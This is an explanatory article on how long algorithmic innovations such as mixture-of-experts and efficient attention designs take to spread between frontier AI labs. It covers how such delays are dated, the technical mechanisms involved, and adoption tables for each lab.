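# How quickly algorithmic innovations spread between frontier AI labs

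## What counts as spread, and how the delay is counted

A frontier lab is a developer whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability currently available. These labs improve their models with more hardware, better data and better methods. An algorithmic innovation is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes a model better or cheaper with the same hardware and data. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use in some form, is probably the best-known example. Innovations rarely stay with one lab for good, because rivals read papers, take apart published models, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. It is hard to settle how many months an innovation takes to spread, or whether it takes longer now than it did in 2023, partly because the answer depends on which events mark the start and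 end of the delay.

How quickly innovations spread affects whether a leading lab could pull away from the rest for good. A lab with better software but no more chips than its competitors has only a few months to use its lead if its techniques reach them in that time. If it can keep the techniques secret for years, it can use each one to help find the next, and the others may never catch up. In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) describes a similar question about whole economies. Some expect imitation and investment by rivals to wear down an early lead, as they have with past technologies, while others think a leader in very advanced AI could entrench itself. When he simulated two competing economies under thousands of different assumptions, he got both outcomes. In GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), Alan Chan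 and his co-authors, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn that automated AI research could squeeze years of progress into months and turn modest leads into decisive ones. A six-month delay would then matter far more than it does today. Even if techniques spread quickly, a leader might still pull away, since in Sytsma's model it can also do so by reinvesting its earnings in hardware.

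How far ahead a delay puts a lab depends on the delay's length and on how much the lab invents during it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagined a set of projects that can each use every public innovation plus whatever they have discovered and kept private. The project with the most private innovations is then ahead, even if its rivals together discover far more, and its private stock keeps growing. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying would, so that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could last. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The weakness in this argument, as he later acknowledged, is that a lead can grow in ideas while shrinking in months. A lead of thirty private ideas amounts to three months if a rival gains ten ideas a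 month, but only one month if the rival gains thirty. If most new ideas are public, faster research shortens the leader's head start unless the leader's private stock grows proportionally.

### How a language model is made

A language model produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that usually total many billions. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. In post-training, they adjust the resulting base model further, using example answers, people's judgements about which of two answers is better, or automatic checks of whether an answer is right. Inference means running the finished model. The parameters stay fixed during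 inference, and the developer pays for computation every time someone uses the model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better techniques. If a lab uses 10^26 operations and has a method that gets the same result with half the arithmetic, its effective compute is 2 × 10^26, the same as that of a rival with twice the chips and the older method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. It estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which implies growth in effective compute of about fifteenfold a year.

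How much of the threefold gain comes from new techniques is uncertain. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, most of it might come from better data, and much of it from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get bigger, with few new discoveries involved.

Labs also differ in what they let outsiders see. Anyone can download and inspect the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but a closed model stays on its developer's servers and outsiders see only its outputs.

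### Which techniques count

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about how to protect techniques from theft, define "algorithmic insights" as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. They exclude model weights, raw datasets, hardware and common knowledge in the field, such as backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each parameter. A new method for cleaning data counts even though the data it produces does not. They sort the insights into three kinds.

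Training-time insights change what a lab trains or how. Examples are the transformer, mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), arithmetic with shorter numbers to save memory, and scaling laws, which labs use to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. These insights have historically produced large, lasting gains.

Post-training insights make an existing base model more capable, usually for little money. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people prefer. The RAND team observes that if a rival had learned the core of RLHF before its publication, it could have improved every model it trained afterwards, though it would not have gained a finished model.

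Inference insights make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers. Quantization, for instance, stores its parameters with fewer digits. Software around the model can let it search, calculate or check its work.

These categories overlap. The same report lists distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, under both training and inference, and it treats mixture-of-experts similarly. The categories still help explain delays, because a rival can apply a post-training method to a model it already has but usually can't adopt a new architecture until its next pretraining run. Some of the delay for training-time techniques is therefore time spent waiting for the next large run.

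### Five dates for one technique

In a hypothetical case, Lab A has a working technique for cheaper training in month 0 and tells nobody. In month 10, Lab A launches a model at a surprisingly low price, and a credible news report attributes the price to the technique. Lab B releases a model that uses the technique in month 13, and Lab C publishes a detailed paper on it in month 14. By month 20, five labs, including Lab A, use it in their main models.

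| Date | What it marks | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Private date | Earliest date for which there is evidence that a lab had the technique working internally | 0 |
| First public sign | Outsiders can first tell, from a paper, a product or a credible report, that the technique exists and works | 10 |
| First follower | Another lab releases a model known to use it | 13 |
| Published recipe | A paper, report or set of weights gives enough detail for another lab to rebuild it | 14 |
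| Widespread adoption | Five of nine leading labs are known to use it in a main model | 20 |

The technique reached the fifth lab 20 months after Lab A began using it privately, 10 months after the first public sign of it, and 6 months after the recipe was published. The quickest rival needed only 3 months from the first public sign. All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. Lab A was ahead of most of the field for 20 months, and most of the field took 10 months to catch up once there was something to copy and 6 months once there were instructions. For the argument about escape, the most relevant interval may be the 13 months between Lab A's first private use and Lab B's release, because after that Lab A is no longer the only lab with the technique.

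The choice of dates has a large effect on the estimated advantage in effective compute. If better techniques triple effective compute each year, a lab whose rivals are *d* months behind in technique has an advantage of 3^(*d*/12). That is about 1.3 times for 3 months, 1.7 times for 6 months, 2.5 times for 10 months, and more than 6 times for 20 months. These figures are upper bounds for any single secret because they rest on the strong assumption that rivals trail on every technique.

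Comparisons between delays are misleading when the delays are counted from different starting points. Someone who counts 20 months for a technique from 2022, starting at the private date, and 6 months for one from 2025, starting at the published recipe, will conclude that spread has become more than three times as fast, though the two techniques may have spread at the same pace. Private dates are also the hardest to find, because outsiders depend on a lab, a former employee or a court to reveal them. Even when the private date is known, the delay runs from Lab A's first internal use to Lab B's release, and Lab B may have been using the technique internally for months before that.

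Measuring widespread adoption requires a fixed list of labs, so that the count doesn't change whenever a new company appears. The panel consists of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Moonshot in China, and Mistral in France. Adoption counts as widespread once five of the nine, a bare majority, use the technique. The drawback is that Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started between 2021 and 2023, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A technique from 2017 could therefore not have reached a fifth lab on this list before 2021, however quickly the four older companies adopted it.

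### Three ways to misread a delay

Techniques that are still secret are missing from the record, which makes measured delays too short. Suppose that labs invented two techniques in early 2025, and that one got out after 4 months while the other will get out after 30. Someone looking in October 2026 would find only the first and report a delay of 4 months, when the true average is 17. Some techniques may never surface at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious signature in the finished model. The distortion is worst for the most recent years, which are the years in dispute. For old techniques, measured delays are too long because the labs in the panel are young. In an uncorrected comparison, the two errors together would make techniques appear to spread faster in 2025 than in 2017, even if labs were getting better at keeping secrets.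 A partial remedy is to record a technique that has reached only two or three labs as "at least 15 months and counting" and keep it in the sample.

Two labs may also invent the same thing independently. They read the same literature, use similar chips and run into the same bottlenecks, so a rival's matching release three months later is weak evidence that anything passed between them. The RAND team treat rediscovery as part of an insight's "shelf life", and think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks while others might do so for years. The leader's head start is the same length whether rivals copied the idea or rediscovered it, but a lab gains little from secrecy if its rivals were about to find the same trick anyway. In practice, copying and rediscovery overlap, because a public sign that something works shows rivals where to look even if it reveals nothing about how it works.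 The RAND team name the concept of reasoning models as one that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer.

Finally, a lab may know a technique and choose not to use it. Its next training run may already be under way, its software may suit a different design, or the gain may be too small to justify the engineering. If Epoch AI is right that some changes help mainly at large scale, a lab with less compute could sensibly ignore them until its training runs grow. A lab may also lack the resources to use a technique, which can look the same from outside. The RAND study notes that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. In all these cases, late adoption reflects a choice or a lack of resources, and treating it as a gap in knowledge makes spread look slower than it was.

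### Four channels

Techniques spread between labs in four main ways. Papers and technical reports describe a method, sometimes in enough detail to reproduce it and sometimes only in enough to show that it works. Released weights let rivals read a model's architecture directly, although the training procedure is harder to recover. Staff who change employers take what they remember with them, and the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried more about leaks through people than about any other kind. Rivals can also study a model's answers, speed and price to infer what its developer did. A paper has a public date, but a newly hired researcher may bring a technique across before there is any public sign that it exists.

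## Technical reports and open weights: mixture-of-experts

Of the four channels, papers and released weights provide the clearest evidence, and mixture-of-experts is one of the easiest techniques to trace through them. Google researchers published the modern version in January 2017. Another lab on the panel first released a main model that outsiders can confirm uses it nearly seven years later, although OpenAI may have released a mixture-of-experts model some months before that. Within about a year of credible signs that the technique worked in a frontier model, most of the panel was using it.

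### How the router works

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from other tokens. It then passes each token separately through a feed-forward network, which holds most of the layer's parameters. In an ordinary (dense) model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model has several of these networks in each layer, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token.

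A small component called the router picks the experts. It multiplies the token's list of numbers, x, by a matrix of trained parameters, W, to get one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest. A function called softmax turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The chosen experts each process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together in proportion to the weights. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wrote the output of a layer with n experts as

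y = G(x)₁·E₁(x) + G(x)₂·E₂(x) + … + G(x)ₙ·Eₙ(x)

In a mixture-of-experts layer, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is its weight. The weight is zero for every expert outside the top k, so the computer can skip those experts. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-weight model from Mistral that uses G(x) = softmax(top-k(x·W)), with eight experts in each layer and k = 2. If the two highest scores are 2.0 for expert 3 and 1.0 for expert 6, softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73·E₃(x) + 0.27·E₆(x).

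Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and nobody assigns a subject to an expert. Jiang and colleagues found little sign that Mixtral's experts specialise by subject, although the *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes experts as smaller models for maths, coding and so on. Mixtral's router sent physics and computing papers, biology abstracts and philosophy to much the same mix of experts. It was more sensitive to form. For instance, it always sent the indentation in code to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers.

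### What it saves

Mixtral's published dimensions are enough to calculate how many parameters it uses per token. Each expert has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or about 176 million parameters. With eight experts in each of 32 layers, the experts hold 45.1 billion parameters. Attention and the vocabulary tables add about 1.6 billion, for a total of 46.7 billion. Each token uses only two experts per layer, or 11.3 billion parameters, plus the 1.6 billion outside the experts. That makes about 12.9 billion parameters per token, a little over a quarter of the total. Running the model still requires memory for all 46.7 billion, because the next token may need any of the experts.

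DeepSeek-V3 uses a much smaller share of its parameters for each token than Mixtral does. The share is about one eighteenth, or 37 billion of 671 billion, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its experts are smaller and more numerous than Mixtral's. The router picks 8 of the 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains, and every token also goes through a shared expert.

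These ratios overstate the gain, because a model that uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters isn't as good as a dense model that uses all 47 billion. Mixtral scored 70.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 69.9% for Meta's dense Llama 2 70B, which does about five times as much arithmetic per token. Some of that advantage didn't come from mixture-of-experts, since Mistral's dense 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.5%, beating Meta's 13-billion-parameter model at 55.6%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, estimates the gain in training efficiency at roughly twofold, and perhaps threefold with DeepSeek's refinements. This figure is rough, because its author admits to having no experience of training language models. If it is right, mixture-of-experts alone is equivalent to about eight months of progress at the historical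 rate.

### What made it hard to use

Four years after the original paper, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) wrote in *Switch Transformers* that complexity, communication overhead and unstable training had held back mixture-of-experts.

Some of the complexity arises because the router tends to settle on the same few experts, as Shazeer and colleagues observed. Those experts get more training, which makes them better, so the router picks them even more often, and the others learn almost nothing. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven load in the training objective and cap the number of tokens each expert can take. In the Switch Transformer design, which sends each token to a single expert, the cap is the average load multiplied by a safety margin. With 8,000 tokens, eight experts and a margin of 1.25, each expert accepts up to 1,250 tokens. If the router sends 1,600 to one of them, 350 skip the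 layer's experts.

Too strong a load-balancing penalty makes the model worse by pushing tokens towards less suitable experts. DeepSeek's engineers mostly replaced the penalty with a correction added to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, they lower the correction slightly for overloaded experts and raise it slightly for underused ones. The weights that combine the experts' outputs still come from the uncorrected scores, so the correction only affects which experts run.

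Communication between chips is a problem because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Different chips hold different experts, and in every layer each token's data must travel to the chips holding its experts and back. Shazeer and colleagues pointed out that graphics chips can calculate thousands of times faster than they can exchange data, so an expert has to do a lot of arithmetic on each number it receives to justify the transfer. The problem was still serious in late 2024. DeepSeek's engineers found that, without special measures, communication would have taken about as much time as computation. They wrote software that did both at once, and they limited each token to experts on at most four of the cluster's servers.

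Unstable training can waste an entire run. Fedus and colleagues tried to speed up training by using 16-bit arithmetic throughout instead of 32-bit, but the model's errors grew out of control. They fixed this by using 32-bit arithmetic in the router alone, and kept nearly all of the 20% gain in speed. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) still described instability as a known weakness of these models, and of large transformers generally, but reported considerable progress against it. DeepSeek reported that it never had to restart V3's training from an earlier point.

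### The adoption record

The 2017 paper put a layer of experts between the layers of a recurrent network, the type of language model that transformers soon replaced. Moving the idea to transformers took more work. In *GShard* (2020), Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters in four days on 2,048 of Google's chips. Their best dense model, with 2.3 billion parameters, had taken six weeks on the same number of chips and translated less well. *Switch Transformers* followed in January 2021 with models of up to a trillion parameters. These were research models, and Google's general-purpose language models were still dense.

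The first frontier model reported to use mixture-of-experts is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the architecture, citing competition and safety. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*, Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI for Microsoft's Bing search engine, hinted on 19 June 2023 that GPT-4 used the technique. The next day George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each.

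Patel and Wong (2023) published a fuller account on 10 July in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. According to leaked details of that account, summarised in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 has sixteen experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two active at a time. The two versions disagree on the number of experts but agree on a total of about 1.8 trillion parameters. That could mean two informed sources or one rumour that changed as it spread. Latent Space, which interviewed Hotz for the podcast episode *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, described the GPT-4 discussion as "mostly rumor". OpenAI made no statement at the time, so the table below marks GPT-4 as unconfirmed.

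The evidence for xAI is firmer. The company published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters that finished pretraining in October 2023. Two of its eight experts run for each token, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1* (2024).

The table gives the release date of each model or paper. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-Max, Llama 4, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss, the evidence is the developer's own announcement.

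| Date | Lab | Model or paper | Evidence | Months after January 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Google | Experts in a recurrent network | Shazeer and colleagues | 0 |
| June 2020 | Google | GShard (translation) | Lepikhin and colleagues | 41 |
| January 2021 | Google | Switch Transformer (research) | Fedus and colleagues | 48 |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Unconfirmed press reports, from June 2023 | 74 |
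| November 2023 | xAI | Grok-1 | Weights, published March 2024 | 82 |
| December 2023 | Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | Weights | 83 |
| February 2024 | Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Announcement | 85 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | Weights | 88 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | Weights and report | 95 |
| January 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max | Announcement | 96 |
| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 | Weights | 99 |
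| April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3 | Weights | 99 |
| July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Weights | 102 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss (open-weight side line) | Weights | 103 |
| Unknown | Anthropic | Unknown | No disclosure | Unknown |

### Two very different delays

The timing of adoption changes little with the choice of which models to count. Leaving aside research models and translation systems, the first confirmed follower was xAI, 82 months after the 2017 paper. If the reports about GPT-4 are right, it was OpenAI, after 74 months. The fifth confirmed lab was Alibaba, after 96 months. Counting GPT-4 makes DeepSeek the fifth, after 88 months. If Qwen2.5-Max is excluded because Alibaba kept its weights private, Meta becomes the fifth confirmed lab, after 99 months.

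Some of this delay arises because the labs in the panel are young, but even if the count starts with *Switch Transformers* in January 2021, the fifth confirmed lab came 48 months later.

The delay after the first public sign of success in a frontier model was much shorter. If the June 2023 reports count as that sign, and OpenAI therefore counts as a user, five labs had the technique by May 2024, 11 months later. Without the reports, the first sign is Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and the fifth confirmed lab also followed 11 months later. Mixtral came before Gemini 1.5 Pro but wasn't a frontier model. Its rating on a public leaderboard in December 2023 was 1121, against 1243 for the best version of GPT-4. The match between the two estimates is a coincidence, but it means the result doesn't depend on believing the leak. Starting from the reports without counting OpenAI gives 19 months, but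 this is inconsistent because it uses the reports to set the start date but not to count labs.

The 11 months is best read as the time most of the panel took to catch up with the first visible user, whatever prompted them, and not as the time the news took to spread. Grok-1 finished pretraining about four months after the reports, and Mixtral came out less than six months after them. Google had been publishing on the technique for years and did not need a leak to consider it. These labs may well have decided to use mixture-of-experts before June 2023, because of the same papers and the same rising costs.

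### Knowing a technique and being able to use it

Secrecy can't explain the long first delay. The formula was public from the start, and *Switch Transformers* came with code and trained models. Google had the knowledge from the beginning, since Noam Shazeer co-wrote all three of its papers in the table. Yet Patel and Wong list its large model PaLM as dense, and Google didn't announce a mixture-of-experts main model until 85 months after the first paper.

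To use a technique in a main model, a lab needs researchers who understand it, software that runs it efficiently on the lab's own chips, a model large enough to benefit from it, and enough confidence to risk an expensive training run on it. Labs understood mixture-of-experts years before they met the other conditions.

The software took the longest to spread. Lepikhin and colleagues wrote that splitting a model across chips by hand took substantial effort, and that engineers had to rework the communication between chips whenever the model's design changed. They solved this by extending Google's compiler, but the extension was built around Google's chips, so labs that trained on Nvidia hardware needed another solution. Fedus and colleagues noted in 2021 that most machine learning software and hardware still favoured dense calculations. By the time Mistral released Mixtral, specialised open-source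 code was available for running experts on Nvidia's chips, and Mistral contributed changes to a popular program for serving models.

Scale mattered because mixture-of-experts saves the most on models that are too expensive to run dense. Patel and Wong argue that the real constraint on bigger models was the cost of serving them. A dense model has to read every parameter from memory for each token it writes. They take about 33 tokens a second as fast enough for nearly all readers, and calculate that a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips at the time couldn't run a dense trillion-parameter model at that speed. A mixture-of-experts model doesn't use most of its parameters for any given token. Labs with smaller models and few users had much less reason to use the design.

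In the Epoch AI article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) found the same dependence on scale in other techniques, such as multi-query attention, a memory-saving method from 2019 that seemed unimportant until models grew. His evidence on mixture-of-experts is indirect, since his team lacked the resources to test it and ran its experiments on a model with only 165 million parameters. Fedus and colleagues found benefits with as few as two experts and modest hardware, which suggests that small-scale evidence was available in 2021, but it evidently didn't persuade most labs to change their main models.

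The remaining explanation is confidence. According to the leaked figures, training GPT-4 cost about $63 million, and a lab that spends that much on one run has good reason to stick with a design that it knows will train. Meta gave this reason in its 2024 report on Llama 3, explaining that it chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. Meta had already heard the news about GPT-4. Soumith Chintala, who worked at Meta and co-founded the software library PyTorch, responded to Hotz's claim in June 2023 by writing "i might have heard the same". Llama 4, Meta's first main mixture-of-experts model, came out 22 months later.

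For most of the seven years after 2017, no lab is known to have used mixture-of-experts in a main model, so none is known to have had a head start from it. If GPT-4 used the technique, as reported, OpenAI's head start over the next user was eight months from GPT-4's release, plus however long OpenAI had already been using it internally.

### What these records can date

A technical report or a set of open weights shows that a lab was using a technique by the date of release. Weights, such as those of Grok-1 and Mixtral, are stronger evidence than reports. A closed lab can confirm in one sentence that it uses a technique and leave out nearly everything else. *Gemini 2.5*, for example, confirms that the models are mixtures of experts.

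Neither technical reports nor open weights show when a lab started using mixture-of-experts. Outsiders learned about Grok-1's design five months after its pretraining ended, and its designers must have chosen mixture-of-experts before pretraining began. Alibaba had published a small mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE, by June 2024, when *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) cited it. That was at least seven months before Qwen2.5-Max, and Alibaba may have been testing larger models in the meantime. OpenAI's gpt-oss shows that the company could build a mixture-of-experts model by August 2025, but not whether GPT-4 was one. Anthropic hasn't said whether it uses the technique, so it may have used it for years or never.

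Labs also do not usually explain why they were slow to adopt a technique. Meta did, and without its explanation an outsider could have concluded from the two years between GPT-4 and Llama 4 that Meta did not know about mixture-of-experts.

The term "mixture-of-experts" also covers designs of very different quality. Mixtral has eight large experts per layer, while DeepSeek-V3 has 256 small ones, a shared expert and a different way of balancing the load. A lab can therefore count as an adopter in 2023 and still lack improvements that, on the blog post's rough estimate, raise the gain from twofold to threefold. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours, against 30.8 million hours on faster chips for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. The gap shows how much the details can matter, but it doesn't isolate the experts' contribution, because DeepSeek also used lower-precision arithmetic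 and a more efficient form of attention.

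## Technical reports and open weights: efficient attention

DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism is one of several efficient designs that labs have published since 2019. Unlike mixture-of-experts, these designs are alternatives to one another, so a lab that has adopted one has less need of the next. This makes it harder to tell from the adoption record how quickly each one spread.

### Why long inputs are expensive

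For each token, an attention layer calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To bring earlier text into the current token, the layer compares the token's query, q, with the key of every token so far. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, written q·k. As in a mixture-of-experts router, softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

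y = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ, where (w₁, …, wₘ) = softmax(q·k₁, …, q·kₘ)

A layer does this many times in parallel with different trained matrices. Each parallel copy is a head.

Long inputs take a lot of computation and memory. Each attention head makes about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Processing each new token also requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which the model stores in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them.

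Take a large model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and 2 bytes per number. The cache for one token takes up

80 × 64 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes,

or about 2.6 MB. The first 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. A text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore needs about 335 GB for a single conversation. The chips also have to read the whole cache for every token they write, which at ten tokens a second means more than 3 TB a second.

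Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, pointed out that chips can do arithmetic up to a hundred times faster than they can read memory. He calculated that, when a model writes text, the ratio of memory access to arithmetic is roughly n/d + 1/b, where n is the length of the text, d is the number of values that represent each token, and b is the number of texts the chips process together. Processing more texts at once reduces only the 1/b term.

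### Sharing keys and values

Shazeer's solution was multi-query attention, in which each head keeps its own queries but all heads share one set of keys and values. With h heads, the n/d term becomes n/(dh). In the 80-layer example, the cache shrinks from 335 GB to about 5 GB. He tested it on a translation model with 211 million parameters and eight heads. The time to generate a token dropped from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while the score on a standard measure of translation quality fell from 26.7 to 26.5.

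Josephson lists Google's PaLM and the open models Falcon and StarCoder among the later models that used multi-query attention. Shazeer's twelvefold speed-up on a small model doesn't fit well with Josephson's view that the benefit shows only at scale. The gain was visible in 2019, but it came from running a model, not training one, and few labs were then serving language models to large numbers of people.

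*FlashAttention* (2022) changed the order of the attention calculation without changing the mathematics. Chips have a small amount of very fast memory and a large amount of slower memory. FlashAttention divides the calculation into blocks that fit in the fast memory, so the chip uses the slower memory far less often. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), it ran two to three times faster than standard software. Its memory use grew in proportion to the text's length instead of its square, although the number of comparisons stayed the same. Because the output is also the same, FlashAttention leaves no trace in a finished model, so outsiders can't use released weights to date its spread.

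In May 2023, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues at Google (2023) proposed a compromise between ordinary and multi-query attention in *GQA*. They divided the heads into groups, each sharing one set of keys and values. With 8 sets for the 64 heads, the example's cache falls from 335 GB to about 42 GB. On Google's T5 XXL model, ordinary attention took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average across their tasks. Multi-query attention took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6, and grouped-query attention with eight groups took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1. Grouped-query attention also seemed to train stably, whereas smaller multi-query models trained from scratch became unstable when fine-tuned on long inputs.

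The grouped-query attention paper also showed how to convert an existing model by averaging the key and value matrices within each group and then continuing training for about 5% of the original run. A lab could therefore adopt the technique without waiting for its next large pretraining run, which is unusual for a change in architecture.

### DeepSeek's compressed and sparse attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. For each token in each layer, the model stores one compressed list of numbers, c, instead of keys and values, and uses trained matrices to rebuild each head's keys and values from it. If c held 1,024 numbers, the 80-layer example would need about 21 GB for 128,000 tokens, half as much as with grouped-query attention.

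*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the model runs this design in two ways. During training and while reading a prompt, it rebuilds separate keys for every head. While generating text, it instead applies the transpose of the rebuilding matrix W to the query, since q·(Wc) = (Wᵀq)·c, where q is the query and c is a stored compressed vector. Every head then reads the same stored vectors, as in multi-query attention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the progression from multi-query to grouped-query to latent attention recovered most of the quality that multi-query attention had lost, but reports finding no figure for the total gain.

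Latent attention reduces the memory but still compares every token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek dealt with the comparisons in V3.2, which it released as an experimental model in September 2025 and in full that December. An inexpensive component called an indexer first gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the formula as

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ),

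where j runs over the indexer's few heads, w is a weight that depends on the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Full latent attention then runs on only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of them.

Sparse attention with fixed patterns predates DeepSeek's version, which selects tokens according to their content. Josephson found the fixed kind in OpenAI's early GPT models. With a context of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek's version cut the average cost to about a third for prompt tokens and a seventh for answer tokens, according to *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*, a blog post that works through DeepSeek's figures. The method doesn't shrink the cache, because each new token may need a different set of 2,048 earlier tokens.

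The design's computation still grows with the square of the sequence length because the indexer processes every pair of tokens, although some enthusiasts say it avoids this. According to an estimate in the post, the indexer does about an eighth of the arithmetic of latent attention, since it is half as wide, calculates no values or outputs, and uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

In some layers, DeepSeek's next model, V4, merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and then applies sparse attention to the merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens but attend to all the merged entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

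### Linear and hybrid designs

Linear attention removes the softmax. The output is then (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + …, which equals the query multiplied by a single matrix, the running sum of the outer products of each key and its value. The model can update this matrix as it reads and discard the individual keys and values, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. However, it can't look up an earlier token exactly, because the matrix blends them all.

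For this reason, labs have mostly combined linear attention with other kinds. Moonshot's Kimi Linear uses it in three quarters of its layers and latent attention in the rest. According to the blog post on subquadratic attention, Moonshot's researchers found that linear attention alone performed poorly at exact copying and precise recall. With a million tokens, the hybrid ran 6.3 times faster and its cache was a quarter of the size. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses the same three-to-one ratio with a different linear component, Gated DeltaNet, which academic and Nvidia researchers had published nine months earlier.

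Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) inventoried 59 model releases in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, mostly using the developers' own reports and published configurations. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 combined different kinds of attention, compared with 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of the 27 classifiable releases from 2026. They chose the models by hand, so these shares don't describe the whole industry, but they found no sign of developers settling on one design.

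### Who adopted which design

Most of the entries below come from Tan and colleagues' inventory, which leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek's models before V2. The entries for xAI, DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and Mistral Large 3 come from what those developers published with their models. Some of the inventory's dates are for technical reports, which can come out a month or two after the model.

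| Design and starting point | Date | Developer | Model | One of the nine labs | Months after start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query (paper, May 2023) | July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2, larger versions | Yes | 2 |
| | September 2023 | Mistral | Mistral 7B | Yes | 4 |
| | November 2023 | xAI | Grok-1 | Yes | 6 |
| | January 2024 | DeepSeek | 67-billion-parameter model | Yes | 8 |
| | June 2024 | Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | No | 13 |
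| | July 2024 | Alibaba | Qwen2 | Yes | 14 |
| Latent (DeepSeek-V2, May 2024) | September 2024 | ModelBest | MiniCPM3-4B | No | 4 |
| | July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Yes | 14 |
| | September 2025 | Meituan | LongCat-Flash | No | 16 |
| | December 2025 | Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | Yes | 19 |
| | February 2026 | Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | No | 21 |
| Content-based sparse (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025) | February 2026 | Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | No | 5 |
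| | June 2026 | Meituan | LongCat-2.0, own variant | No | 9 |
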